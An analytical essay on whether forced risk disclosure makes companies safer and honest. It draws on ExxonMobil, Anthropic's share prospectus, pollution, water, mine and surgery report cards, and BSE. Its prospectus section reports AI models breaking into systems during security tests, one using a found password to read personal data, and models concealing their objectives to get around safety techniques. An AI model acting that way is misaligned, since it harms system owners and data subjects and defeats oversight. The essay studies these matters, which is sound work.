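In 2018, New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil for fraud, accusing it of telling investors that it planned for climate policies costing as much as $80 per ton of carbon dioxide by 2040 while using lower costs in its internal planning. The attorney general relied on the Martin Act, a state law that doesn't require prosecutors to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

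ExxonMobil replied that the higher figure was an estimate of how much climate policies around the world would reduce demand for oil and gas, while the lower one was an estimate of what particular projects would have to pay for their own emissions. In December 2019, after a 12-day trial, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for the company. He found no material misstatement that had misled a reasonable investor, and noted that the state had produced no investor who claimed to have been misled. He also doubted that reasonable investors would base decisions on speculative costs 20 or 30 years away.

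The ruling doesn't settle whether ExxonMobil was frank with the public about climate change, including its own research. Ostrager wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case".

A prosecutor who sued an AI lab over its staff's extinction estimates would face similar problems. The lab could say that its official statements were about present models, while the estimates were about future ones. It could also say that investors don't buy shares because of a researcher's guess about the next decade.

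### What Anthropic told investors

The State of AI, a newsletter, pointed out in September 2026 that talking about extinction had had unusually few drawbacks for Anthropic and had helped it stand out from its rivals. Now officers and directors would have to sign a document describing the risks. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) imagined a joke version in which the company offered no guarantee that its products would not bring down civilization.

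In the prospectus it published on October 26, Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. It added that people had raised such concerns "within our organization" as well as outside it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in a share offering.

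Anthropic also gave details of its models' behavior, including the four break-ins during security tests. In one, a model used a password it had found to take over a system and then read someone's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. This is compatible with its September finding that the models had been reckless, because a model can act recklessly while carrying out an assigned task.

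Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thought the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

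He makes a good point about grammar. "Concerns have been raised" makes it sound as though some employees are worried and management has noted it. But Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10%, and Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has given a p(doom) of 10% to 25%. As chief executive, Amodei had to sign the registration statement, yet an investor who read only the sentence about concerns would not guess that he shared them.

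Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic presented "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as its core business plan, and told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't succeed. This is the process that worries Hubinger most. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic did warn that AI's contribution to its research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". But Anthropic mostly described the danger to investors as something that "could adversely affect our business", while its researchers describe it as a threat to everyone.

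This is at least a large emphasis gap, and the sentence about concerns comes close to a belief gap. A court would probably not treat it as a half-truth, because judges ask whether a missing fact would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available to investors, and newspapers had already printed Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates.

### Do long lists of risks inform anyone?

Anthropic's prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Ortutay notes that SpaceX's devoted only 38. By Axios' count, Anthropic used 69,800 words on risks and Meta had used 15,600. But length is a poor measure of danger, since Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't thought to threaten civilization, used 50,400.

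Companies have good legal reasons to list every risk. Omitting one can lead to a lawsuit, while adding a paragraph takes little effort. Courts are also more forgiving of an overly optimistic forecast if the company clearly warned investors about what might go wrong. But if every company warns of every danger, readers can't tell which ones executives seriously worry about.

Research suggests that investors still learn from these lists. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that riskier companies wrote more about their risks, and that share prices reflected what they wrote. In 2016 Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often companies' risk sections named particular people, places, dates and amounts. Investors reacted more strongly to the more specific sections, and analysts could judge those companies' risks better.

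By that standard, Anthropic's best-known warning, about existential risk, is among its less useful ones, because any AI lab could print it unchanged. Its statement that four of its own models had broken into real systems is specific to Anthropic. The company also stated that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which avoided the mistake that shareholders accused Facebook of making.

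Anthropic could have made the general warning more informative by giving the range of its leaders' estimates, with the period and conditions each estimate assumed. Its lawyers might have objected that this would invite lawsuits, but Amodei had already given the most awkward estimate himself.

### The people the law leaves out

Securities law protects people who buy and sell investments. Someone who would die in an AI disaster but never bought a share can't sue under Rule 10b-5, however badly a lab misled her. Regulation FD doesn't protect her either. It stops a lab from favouring some investors over others, but doesn't entitle her to information the lab has withheld from all investors.

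The chance of extinction also has little effect on which assets an investor should choose. Suppose an Anthropic share will be worth $150 in five years if AI goes well, and a government bond that costs the same today will be worth $120. If AI kills everyone, both will be worth nothing. The share is the better purchase whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%. A higher chance might persuade the investor to save less and spend more now, but it gives her no reason to prefer the bond. The difference between 1% and 20% matters a great deal, however, to a voter deciding whether to let the labs continue.

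A rising share price is therefore weak evidence that investors disbelieved the warnings. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price on December 4, 2026. Buyers may have thought extinction unlikely, or they may have seen that no other investment would protect them from it. Investors' interests are closer to the public's when it comes to smaller disasters, because an accident that killed a thousand people could ruin one lab without bringing down the rest of the market.

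Securities law also places fewer requirements on labs that have not sold shares to the public. OpenAI confidentially filed a draft registration statement on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic filed its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). As of December 4, it was still private and planned to list in 2027. OpenAI doesn't have to publish the draft until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

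In early December, OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion from investors. Regulation FD doesn't yet apply to OpenAI, so it can legally show the investors it approaches risk assessments that it keeps from everyone else. But it may not mislead them, because Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales.

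## Do rules that force companies to disclose hazards make people safer?

Securities law informs people who might buy shares, but other rules make companies disclose hazards to the people exposed to them, such as a factory's neighbours or a surgeon's patients. Disclosure could change what a company does because customers may go elsewhere, investors may sell, neighbours may complain to politicians, and regulators may notice a problem they had missed. Managers may also act on a number they had never had to look at.

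### Pollution that fell on paper

The best-known of these rules created the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress passed it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the government publishes the figures for each plant. Reported releases of the chemicals that were on the list throughout 1988 to 1999 fell by nearly half over that period.

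The fall in reported releases is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks. The rule applied to the whole country at once, which left no similar group of factories to compare, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which may also have reduced releases. Factories are also allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new method of estimation can lower the reported figure without cutting pollution. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors. The readings did not always show the large falls that factories had reported, and the reports on lead and nitric acid looked especially unreliable.

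Hamilton found that polluters' share prices fell when the inventory's first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. But Konar and Cohen also used the companies' own reports to measure those cuts.

Neighbours had a harder time using the figures. *Information Disclosure Policy*, by Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, describes the inventory as so large and complex that reading the raw data takes significant expertise, which is why some state governments published simpler analyses. A woman who learns that the plant down the road released 10,000 pounds of a solvent still doesn't know how much of it she breathed in, or whether that amount is dangerous.

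### Water suppliers who had to write to their customers

Drinking water provides better evidence, because the law treated large and small suppliers differently. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report that lists any violations of safety standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail the report to their customers. Smaller ones can publish it locally, and the smallest need only provide it on request.

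*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Before the rule, large suppliers broke a standard about once every two years. In their summary, Bennear and Olmstead report that the mailing requirement cut these suppliers' violations by 30 to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) found a similar effect nationally, using records on 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. It matched suppliers that had to publish a report with similar suppliers that served 500 people or fewer and did not have to. Publishing reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted until the data ended. Mailing the report had no clear additional effect. The reduction depended partly on the larger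 suppliers, because one version of the analysis that excluded those serving more than 10,000 people found no effect.

It isn't obvious why suppliers improved. They had little reason to fear losing sales, since nearly every supplier is a local monopoly and people drink only a tiny share of the water they buy. Bennear and Olmstead earlier thought political pressure was the likeliest explanation. Suppliers already had to report violations to the state, so the new reports gave managers no new information. But if pressure from customers were the cause, one might expect bigger improvements in richer, better-educated or more environmentally minded communities. Baker and colleagues found no consistent sign of this, and concluded that operators had probably learned to run their systems better. They had no data on what operators did, though, and the same pattern could appear if managers disliked putting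 their names to bad reports that their neighbours could read.

Suppliers could also have improved their records without making the water safer. Chlorine kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could reduce one kind of violation by risking another. Baker and colleagues checked for this and found no evidence of it, although the government regulated few by-products at the time and violations for them were rare. They couldn't check whether suppliers had timed or chosen their water samples to avoid finding a problem, as earlier researchers had found some doing. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the federal database.

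### Mine safety records that were already public

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed companies that own mines to include the mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already find these records on the federal mine safety agency's website. The rule was therefore a test of whether it matters where a company discloses information that is already public.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to follow the disclosure rule with mines whose owners did not. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Labour productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies spent time or money on safety. Mine operators report their own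 injuries, but government inspectors issue the citations, so misreporting is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

Investors probably caused much of the effect. When a company received an order about an imminent danger, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much if the order appeared in a financial filing as well as on the agency's website. The typical share price reaction to a safety citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Fund managers read financial filings and may never have visited the agency's website.

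The mining result suggests that Anthropic's prospectus could influence the company even where it repeated facts Anthropic had already published, such as the four break-ins by its models. But investors punish a mine owner because accidents cost the owner money, and a danger that fell mostly on other people would cost the company less.

### Surgeons who turned away the sickest patients

New York began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients by hospital at the end of 1990 and by surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania started publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients had been, but a surgeon examining a patient can see warning signs that a database doesn't record.

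Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients. 80 of them each have a 1% chance of dying and 20 sicker ones each have a 10% chance, but the state can't tell the two groups apart when it publishes her death rate. On average, 2.8 of the 100 die. If she turns away ten of the sicker patients, an average of 1.8 of the remaining 90 die, and her published death rate falls from 2.8% to 2%. But if the ten she refused each have a 20% chance of dying without surgery, an average of two of them die, and total deaths rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

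In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found evidence that report cards led surgeons to avoid sicker patients. They compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states between 1987 and 1994, measuring illness by the time each patient had spent in hospital the year before and the cost of that care. By these measures, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7 to 5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, showed no such change. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons admitted that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

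Bypass operations increased, but only among healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%. Average hospital spending also rose. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

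Researchers who had studied only surgery patients concluded the opposite, that the report cards had greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues got roughly the same result when they used that method on their own data. They saw the harm only when they studied everyone who might have needed surgery, including those who never got it.

A lab could respond to a published count of accidents in the same way. If the count includes accidents during safety tests, the lab can lower it by running fewer of the tests most likely to go wrong, but it would then know less about its models.

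### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

Companies also disclose facts about themselves, such as that they profit from the product they are describing. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that such disclosures can make it harder for listeners to discount what they hear, though they ought to make it easier.

In one experiment, 147 students played a guessing game with jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Some students, the guessers, saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more the closer they came to its value. Others, the advisers, examined the jar closely and sent a guesser a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and the rest earned more when it was too high. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, the guessers learned about it. Cain's dissertation gives the results.

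| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What advisers privately thought | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| What they told the guesser | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| What the guesser answered | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated their private estimates by about $3 when the conflict was hidden and by about $7 when they disclosed it. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the additional exaggeration. Their average answer was almost exactly right, but only because the exaggeration happened to cancel out people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual answers were more scattered, so the typical error was larger.

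Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advice got worse. Advisers may have expected guessers to discount it and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. The same pattern appeared when 261 people estimated the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $236,000, and those who had disclosed their conflict suggested $255,000.

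In 2019 Sah repeated the house price experiment first published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. The effect on the people they advised was much less clear. There was little sign that disclosure made advisees' estimates higher or less accurate, though advisees earned less with disclosure when Sah combined the results of both studies.

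Disclosing a conflict of interest may make advice more biased even when advisers have a reputation to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy let clients rate their advisers from one to five stars and use the ratings to choose between them. Advisers earned a bonus if the client picked a particular jar. The advisers showed no systematic bias towards that jar when the bonus was secret, but did when clients knew about it. The study had only 72 participants.

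Other experiments have found that disclosure makes advisers more honest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made lying too easy to detect. In one, clients could choose to punish bad advice, and the system then automatically punished any adviser who had lied. Real doctors can usually say they believed what they recommended, and often they did. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the argument applies well to AI forecasts. If an executive says the risk is low and turns out to be wrong, nobody can easily show that he didn't believe it.

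These experiments used strangers playing for a few dollars, so they can't show how lab executives would behave. But they give a reason not to be satisfied when a lab admits that it has a commercial interest in its models. Listeners still don't know how much to adjust for that interest, and the speaker may feel freer to exaggerate after admitting it. Cain and Banker add that people sometimes follow advice they distrust because refusing would seem like an accusation. A junior official facing a famous lab founder might well feel this pressure.

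### A p(doom) compared with a count of incidents

Disclosure worked best for mines and water, where there were standard measures of safety, someone who could respond to them, and at least a partial check on the figures. The pollution reports lacked a reliable check, and surgeons found a way to improve their scores that hurt patients. The table applies those three conditions to two things an AI lab might publish, along with a fourth, that the lab can't improve its figures in ways that cause harm.

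| Condition | "Our chief executive's p(doom) is 10%" | "Our models caused 12 serious incidents this year" |
|---|---|---|
| Can people compare companies? | No, because speakers mean different events and periods | Only if labs share a definition and say how much their models did |
| Can someone act on it? | Voters and lawmakers can, but it doesn't help a customer find a safer lab | Customers, insurers, regulators and the lab's own managers can |
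| Can someone check it? | Only against what the executive says in private | Yes, using the lab's records and reports from victims |
| Is it hard to improve without becoming safer? | No, he can give a lower number | Only if someone checks how hard the lab looks |

A p(doom) is therefore a poor tool for making a lab behave more safely. It is mostly a forecast about the whole industry, so a customer who leaves a lab because its chief executive said 10% may end up with a rival whose chief executive privately thinks the same. Voters still need the estimate, because a lab with no serious incidents this year could be about to build something it can't control.

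The incident count is more useful for judging a lab's present conduct, but it can make the lab that searches hardest for incidents look worse. Suppose Lab A has 100 serious incidents and finds 90 of them, while Lab B has 300 and finds 60. A reader who sees only the published totals will think Lab B is safer. An auditor could correct for this by planting 50 staged incidents in Lab B's records. If the lab finds 10 of them, it is probably catching about 20% of the real ones too, so its 60 reported incidents suggest a true total of around 300. This works only if the staged incidents are about as hard to spot as real ones.

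Timing also matters when people have to protect themselves. Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions* describes research by the economist Michelle Marcus on water suppliers in North Carolina. When suppliers told households about a less severe violation within a day, bottled water sales rose by 40% on average. Later warnings had no effect on sales. The yearly water reports seem to have changed what suppliers did, but they arrive far too late to help anyone decide what to drink. They may not be very good reports, either. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, found that they had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use.

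Officials receive California's incident reports quickly but will publish only anonymous, combined figures. Regulators could act on the reports, but the figures wouldn't help a hospital choose between two labs' models, because they wouldn't show which lab had the incidents.

### Why there is no such evidence on AI rules yet

No study with a comparison group has yet shown that a transparency law changed how AI developers behave. California's law has been in force only since January 2026, and New York's hasn't taken effect. Labs did many new things in 2026, including publishing more about their models' misbehaviour, but serious accidents, new models, a White House agreement or, in Anthropic's case, a share offering could also explain these changes.

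California's law requires more of large developers than of smaller ones, as the water rules did with suppliers, but researchers would learn less from comparing the two groups. Baker and colleagues had tens of thousands of water suppliers to compare, while there are only a handful of large frontier developers. The smaller companies also train different models and have different customers, so their behavior is weak evidence of what the large ones would have done without the law.

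The number of incidents labs report would be a poor measure of whether a disclosure law makes people safer. A law that makes labs look for incidents will probably raise that number, even if their models become safer. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was preparing records for an outside evaluator. The number of break-ins that the affected companies discover themselves would be a better measure, because a lab can't lower it by searching its own records less carefully.

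## What happens to trust when a hidden assessment comes out

A leak, a lawsuit or a resignation may reveal a lab's view of a risk even where no law makes the lab publish it. People who want labs to say the same thing everywhere often warn that a lab caught saying something else in private will lose credibility. An exposure can make people distrust the speaker, distrust everyone in the same field, or change their minds about the danger. One of these effects can occur without the others, but someone who learns that a company hid its fears may both trust the company less and fear its product more.

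### What ExxonMobil told different readers

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents by Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, which the two companies formed by merging in 1999. The documents included advertisements, which were short essays that the company paid The New York Times to print on its opinion page. The two Harvard researchers recorded whether each document accepted that global warming is real and caused by people, doubted it, did both, or took no position. One of them coded every document. To check the coding, both separately coded a random sample of 36, and they agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

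| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | Doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | At most 5% |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Newspaper advertisements | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

The percentages cover only documents that took a position. The rest were mixed, or expressed doubts that Supran and Oreskes considered reasonable at the time. They counted doubts about whether warming was real as reasonable until 1990, and doubts about whether people were causing it as reasonable until 1995, because the United Nations' panel of climate scientists reached those conclusions in those years.

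The figure for internal documents depends heavily on this allowance. Without it, 61% were mixed, 22% expressed only doubt, and just 17% accepted human-caused warming without qualification. A 1982 Exxon briefing estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C, but also said there was no clear evidence yet that warming had begun. Both statements could be true. In private, Exxon's staff took the danger seriously but were unsure about it, and the company put only the uncertainty in its advertisements.

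Nearly all the internal documents date from before 1990 and most of the advertisements from later, but the record from the 1990s suggests that the company hadn't simply changed its mind. In 1995 Mobil helped write an industry primer, which concluded that climate contrarians had no convincing arguments against the standard account of warming. Two years later a Mobil advertisement stated, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play", a contradiction that is hard to explain as a difference of emphasis.

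ExxonMobil's defense was that it had researched climate change openly for decades. Supran and Oreskes agree that it didn't suppress its science. But other researchers had cited the company's typical peer-reviewed paper only 21 times, which suggests tens or hundreds of readers, while its advertisements reached millions. A lab that softens what it says about risk in interviews has the same problem if its only frank passage is deep inside a 186-page risk report.

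In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected that the study had used Mobil's advertisements to show that Exxon was inconsistent. He complained that it covered a tiny share of the advertisements and that the campaign group Greenpeace had selected the ones it used, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. He also cited a critical review of the study's method that ExxonMobil had commissioned.

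Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that most of the company's advertisements had nothing to do with climate. They also cited a 1983 Mobil report that put the likely warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 1.7 to 3.3°C and warned that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Mobil therefore knew about the danger independently of Exxon.

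In an addendum, Supran and Oreskes repeated the analysis after searching 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt. Over all years the share was 51%, partly because later advertisements accepted warming indirectly by discussing how to cut emissions. The wider search narrows the contrast somewhat but doesn't remove it. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. ExxonMobil was fighting lawsuits, a Rockefeller charity had helped pay for the original study, and Inside Climate News had published many of the internal documents.

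### What the exposure cost the company

Journalists published the Exxon documents in 2015. *Climate Crimes Poll* (2021), a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults for Covering Climate Now, VICE News and The Guardian, found that about 32% had a negative opinion of Exxon, 43% were neutral and 22% were positive. BP's negative rating was almost the same, at 33%, and Facebook's was 57%. So the exposure had not made Exxon stand out from its competitors, either because few people had heard about it or because few cared.

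YouGov then had everyone read a paragraph saying that Exxon had known about climate change since 1977 and had spread misinformation about it. The share who believed that oil and gas companies had lied to suppress public awareness of climate change rose from 55% before reading it to 69% afterwards. Vice reported that Republicans, whose party is friendlier to the oil industry, also became more willing to believe that these companies had known about climate change and contributed to it.

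The share who believed that the government had lied fell from 56% to 52%, which suggests that the distrust didn't spread to every institution. It may have spread from Exxon to other oil companies, but people could also have agreed that "oil and gas companies" had lied while thinking only of Exxon. Belief in the danger hardly changed, with 7% answering that climate change doesn't exist before the paragraph and 8% afterwards.

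The poll had no control group, and the paragraph compared Exxon with tobacco companies, so some people may have given the answer they thought YouGov wanted. Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

The exposure of its internal documents may have hurt ExxonMobil more in court than in public opinion. State and local governments have used the documents in lawsuits that seek money for climate damage. New York's securities case failed in 2019, but the company still had to defend itself. Similarly, an AI lab could keep its customers after a leak but spend the next ten years responding to subpoenas.

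### Reassurance that officials believed

A speaker can lose the public's trust without lying. For years British officials told people that beef was safe, despite an epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. In 1990 scientists found a similar disease in a cat and began to take the danger to people much more seriously. That year the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in public. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* reported that the human form had killed 77 people by October 2000.

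The official BSE Inquiry (2000) concluded that the government had not lied, because it sincerely believed the risk was remote. The government had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, but the inquiry called its campaign of reassurance a mistake. After the 1996 announcement, the public "felt that they had been betrayed" and lost confidence in what the government told them about risk more generally.

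Whenever people became worried, officials repeated that there was no evidence that BSE could pass to humans. They never told the public that scientists had changed their assessment, the BBC reported. This kind of half-truth is easy to commit because "no evidence" can mean either that researchers looked hard and found nothing or that it is too early to tell. The human disease takes years to appear, so the absence of patients in 1990 was little evidence that the risk was low.

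AI labs use similar wording. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that its models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Such a statement is much more informative if the lab also explains how it looked for this behavior and how likely it was to detect it.

The inquiry also found that expert advisers had repeatedly softened their assessments to avoid alarming people. According to The Independent, the inquiry recommended that advisory committees stop doing this. The ministers may have been sincere partly because their advisers' warnings were weaker than they should have been. The same thing could happen in a lab if researchers soften a report for executives, who then honestly repeat it in public.

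An inquiry can establish what officials knew, but measuring trust requires surveys before and after the disclosure. It is also hard to say how much of the anger came from the reassurance, because the public learned at the same moment that officials had misled them and that beef might kill them. A government that had been frank about the uncertainty would still have faced furious families. The inquiry did conclude, in a passage that the later Infected Blood Inquiry quotes, that the government's giving the impression of no risk to humans was "a significant factor" in the feeling of betrayal.

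### Emails that revealed no fraud

In November 2009 someone released private emails between British and American climate scientists without permission. Critics claimed that the emails showed misconduct. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports that several investigations found no support for this claim and nothing that undermined the conclusion that people are warming the planet. The case therefore shows what can happen to trust when private messages only appear to show misconduct.

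In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues compared nationally representative surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. Over that period, people became less likely to believe in climate change, less worried about it and less trusting of scientists. The researchers concluded that the Climategate emails had contributed significantly to these changes. But they found that trust fell mainly among people with conservative politics or a strongly individualistic outlook. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

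The emails can't easily explain the whole decline. The Stanford survey found that by June 2010 only about a third of Americans remembered hearing about them, and 71% of that third couldn't recall any details. So roughly one American in ten remembered what the story was about. People can still lose trust because of a story they later forget, or because politicians and commentators they follow have changed their tone. But Leiserowitz and colleagues also considered a weak economy, a new president and Congress, less news coverage of the climate and an unusual winter as possible causes. Two surveys more than a year apart can't fully separate these causes.

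The audience's politics probably mattered because the climate scientists' emails gave people who already disliked climate policy a reason to reject the science behind it. Someone who trusted the scientists could read the same emails as ordinary talk between colleagues. Reactions to an AI researcher's leaked messages would presumably be similar, and people who already suspect the labs of hype would find it there.

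People's beliefs about a danger seem to move towards what they think the speaker was hiding. The British public learned that BSE was more dangerous than officials had told them. Climate skeptics thought the Climategate emails showed that scientists had been exaggerating, and concern about the climate fell. Exposure can damage trust in a speaker whether he understated a risk or overstated it, but it can raise fear of the risk in the first case and lower it in the second.

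### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

We can't tell from these cases what would have happened if the speaker had been open from the start. Experiments can test that by giving similar people different messages. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues showed messages about a vaccine to more than 13,000 people, about half American and half Danish. Some read vague reassurance, some a clear account of a vaccine with good features, and others an equally clear account of one with drawbacks.

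| Message | Willingness to be vaccinated | Trust in health authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, with good or neutral facts | Higher | Higher |
| Clear, with drawbacks | Lower | Higher |
| Vague and reassuring | No gain | Lower, with more belief in conspiracy theories |

A health authority with bad news about a vaccine therefore faces a trade-off. If it describes the drawbacks, fewer people will accept this vaccine, but more will trust what it says about the next one. Vague reassurance lowered trust without increasing acceptance. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that hesitancy based on known drawbacks is easier to address, because officials can explain why the vaccine may still be worth taking. People who suspect a cover-up have less reason to listen to that explanation.

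A later British experiment found a smaller benefit from openness. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomized trials. In the first, 2,928 adults each read one of three messages about a vaccine, including a persuasive one adapted from the health service's website, according to The Communication Initiative. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers found a balanced account of benefits, risks and uncertainties no less trustworthy than the persuasive message. Those who had started out neutral or negative about the vaccine found the balanced account slightly more trustworthy.

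Both experiments probably understate the harm vagueness does, because participants judged a message immediately and nobody later told them what it had left out. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives some idea of the longer-term effect. Of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said the way scientists and politicians had talked about COVID-19 had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group felt that important information was missing. The respondents already had doubts and may have misjudged why they changed their minds, but their answers suggest that poor communication about one product can damage trust in others.

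The results carry over to AI with one important difference. Health authorities wanted people to accept the vaccines because vaccination saved lives, so an honest message that put people off also harmed the public. If a lab's honesty makes people want less AI, the lab loses, but the public may not. If the danger is as large as many researchers at the labs believe, greater caution among customers and voters could be the right response.

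### When it pays to soften the public line

Suppose a lab gains 1 unit a year by sounding calmer in public than in private, for example because it can raise money more easily. Each year there is a 10% chance that its private view comes out, in which case it loses 15 units. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 units a year, which is more than it gains, so sounding calmer leaves it worse off on average. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is 0.75 units, and sounding calmer leaves it better off. The break-even chance is 1/15, or about 6.7% a year.

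The result depends just as much on the size of the loss. Exxon's unremarkable ratings in 2021 suggest that exposure sometimes does little harm to a company's standing with the public. If the lab loses 5 units instead of 15, it benefits from softening until the yearly chance of exposure reaches 20%. The claim that honesty is always in a lab's own interest is therefore too strong.

The lab also bears only part of the loss when a hidden assessment comes out. Suppose the lab would lose 5 units and others would lose another 10, because the public would stop believing honest labs and independent researchers too. If the chance of exposure is 10% a year, the lab expects to lose 0.5 units a year and gain 1 by softening its public statements, so it will keep softening them. The expected loss to everyone, including the lab, is 1.5 units, which is more than the lab gains. The public can rely less on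 a lab's self-interest to keep it honest when the damage to the rest of the field is larger.

An executive's interests can also differ from the company's. If a hidden assessment has a 10% chance of coming out each year, an executive who plans to leave after four years has a 66% chance (0.9^4) of leaving before it does. Her successor inherits the old statements and can't erase them by speaking frankly from then on.

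The first climate advertisement in Supran and Oreskes's original sample appeared in 1989, 26 years before journalists published the internal documents. If the yearly chance of exposure had been 10%, the documents would have had about a 6% chance of staying private that long, compared with about 26% if the yearly chance had been 5%. One company's case isn't enough to establish the true rate, but whoever approved the first advertisements could reasonably have expected to retire before anyone found out.

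### Why AI labs are easier to expose

An AI lab's leaders should expect to be found out sooner, because so many people know the lab's private view. One scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-wrote 72% of the peer-reviewed climate papers that Supran and Oreskes studied. At a frontier lab, hundreds of technical staff may hear colleagues and managers discuss the danger. If each insider independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the lab's private view in a given year, 69 insiders are enough to push the chance that at least one does so past the 6.7% break-even point.

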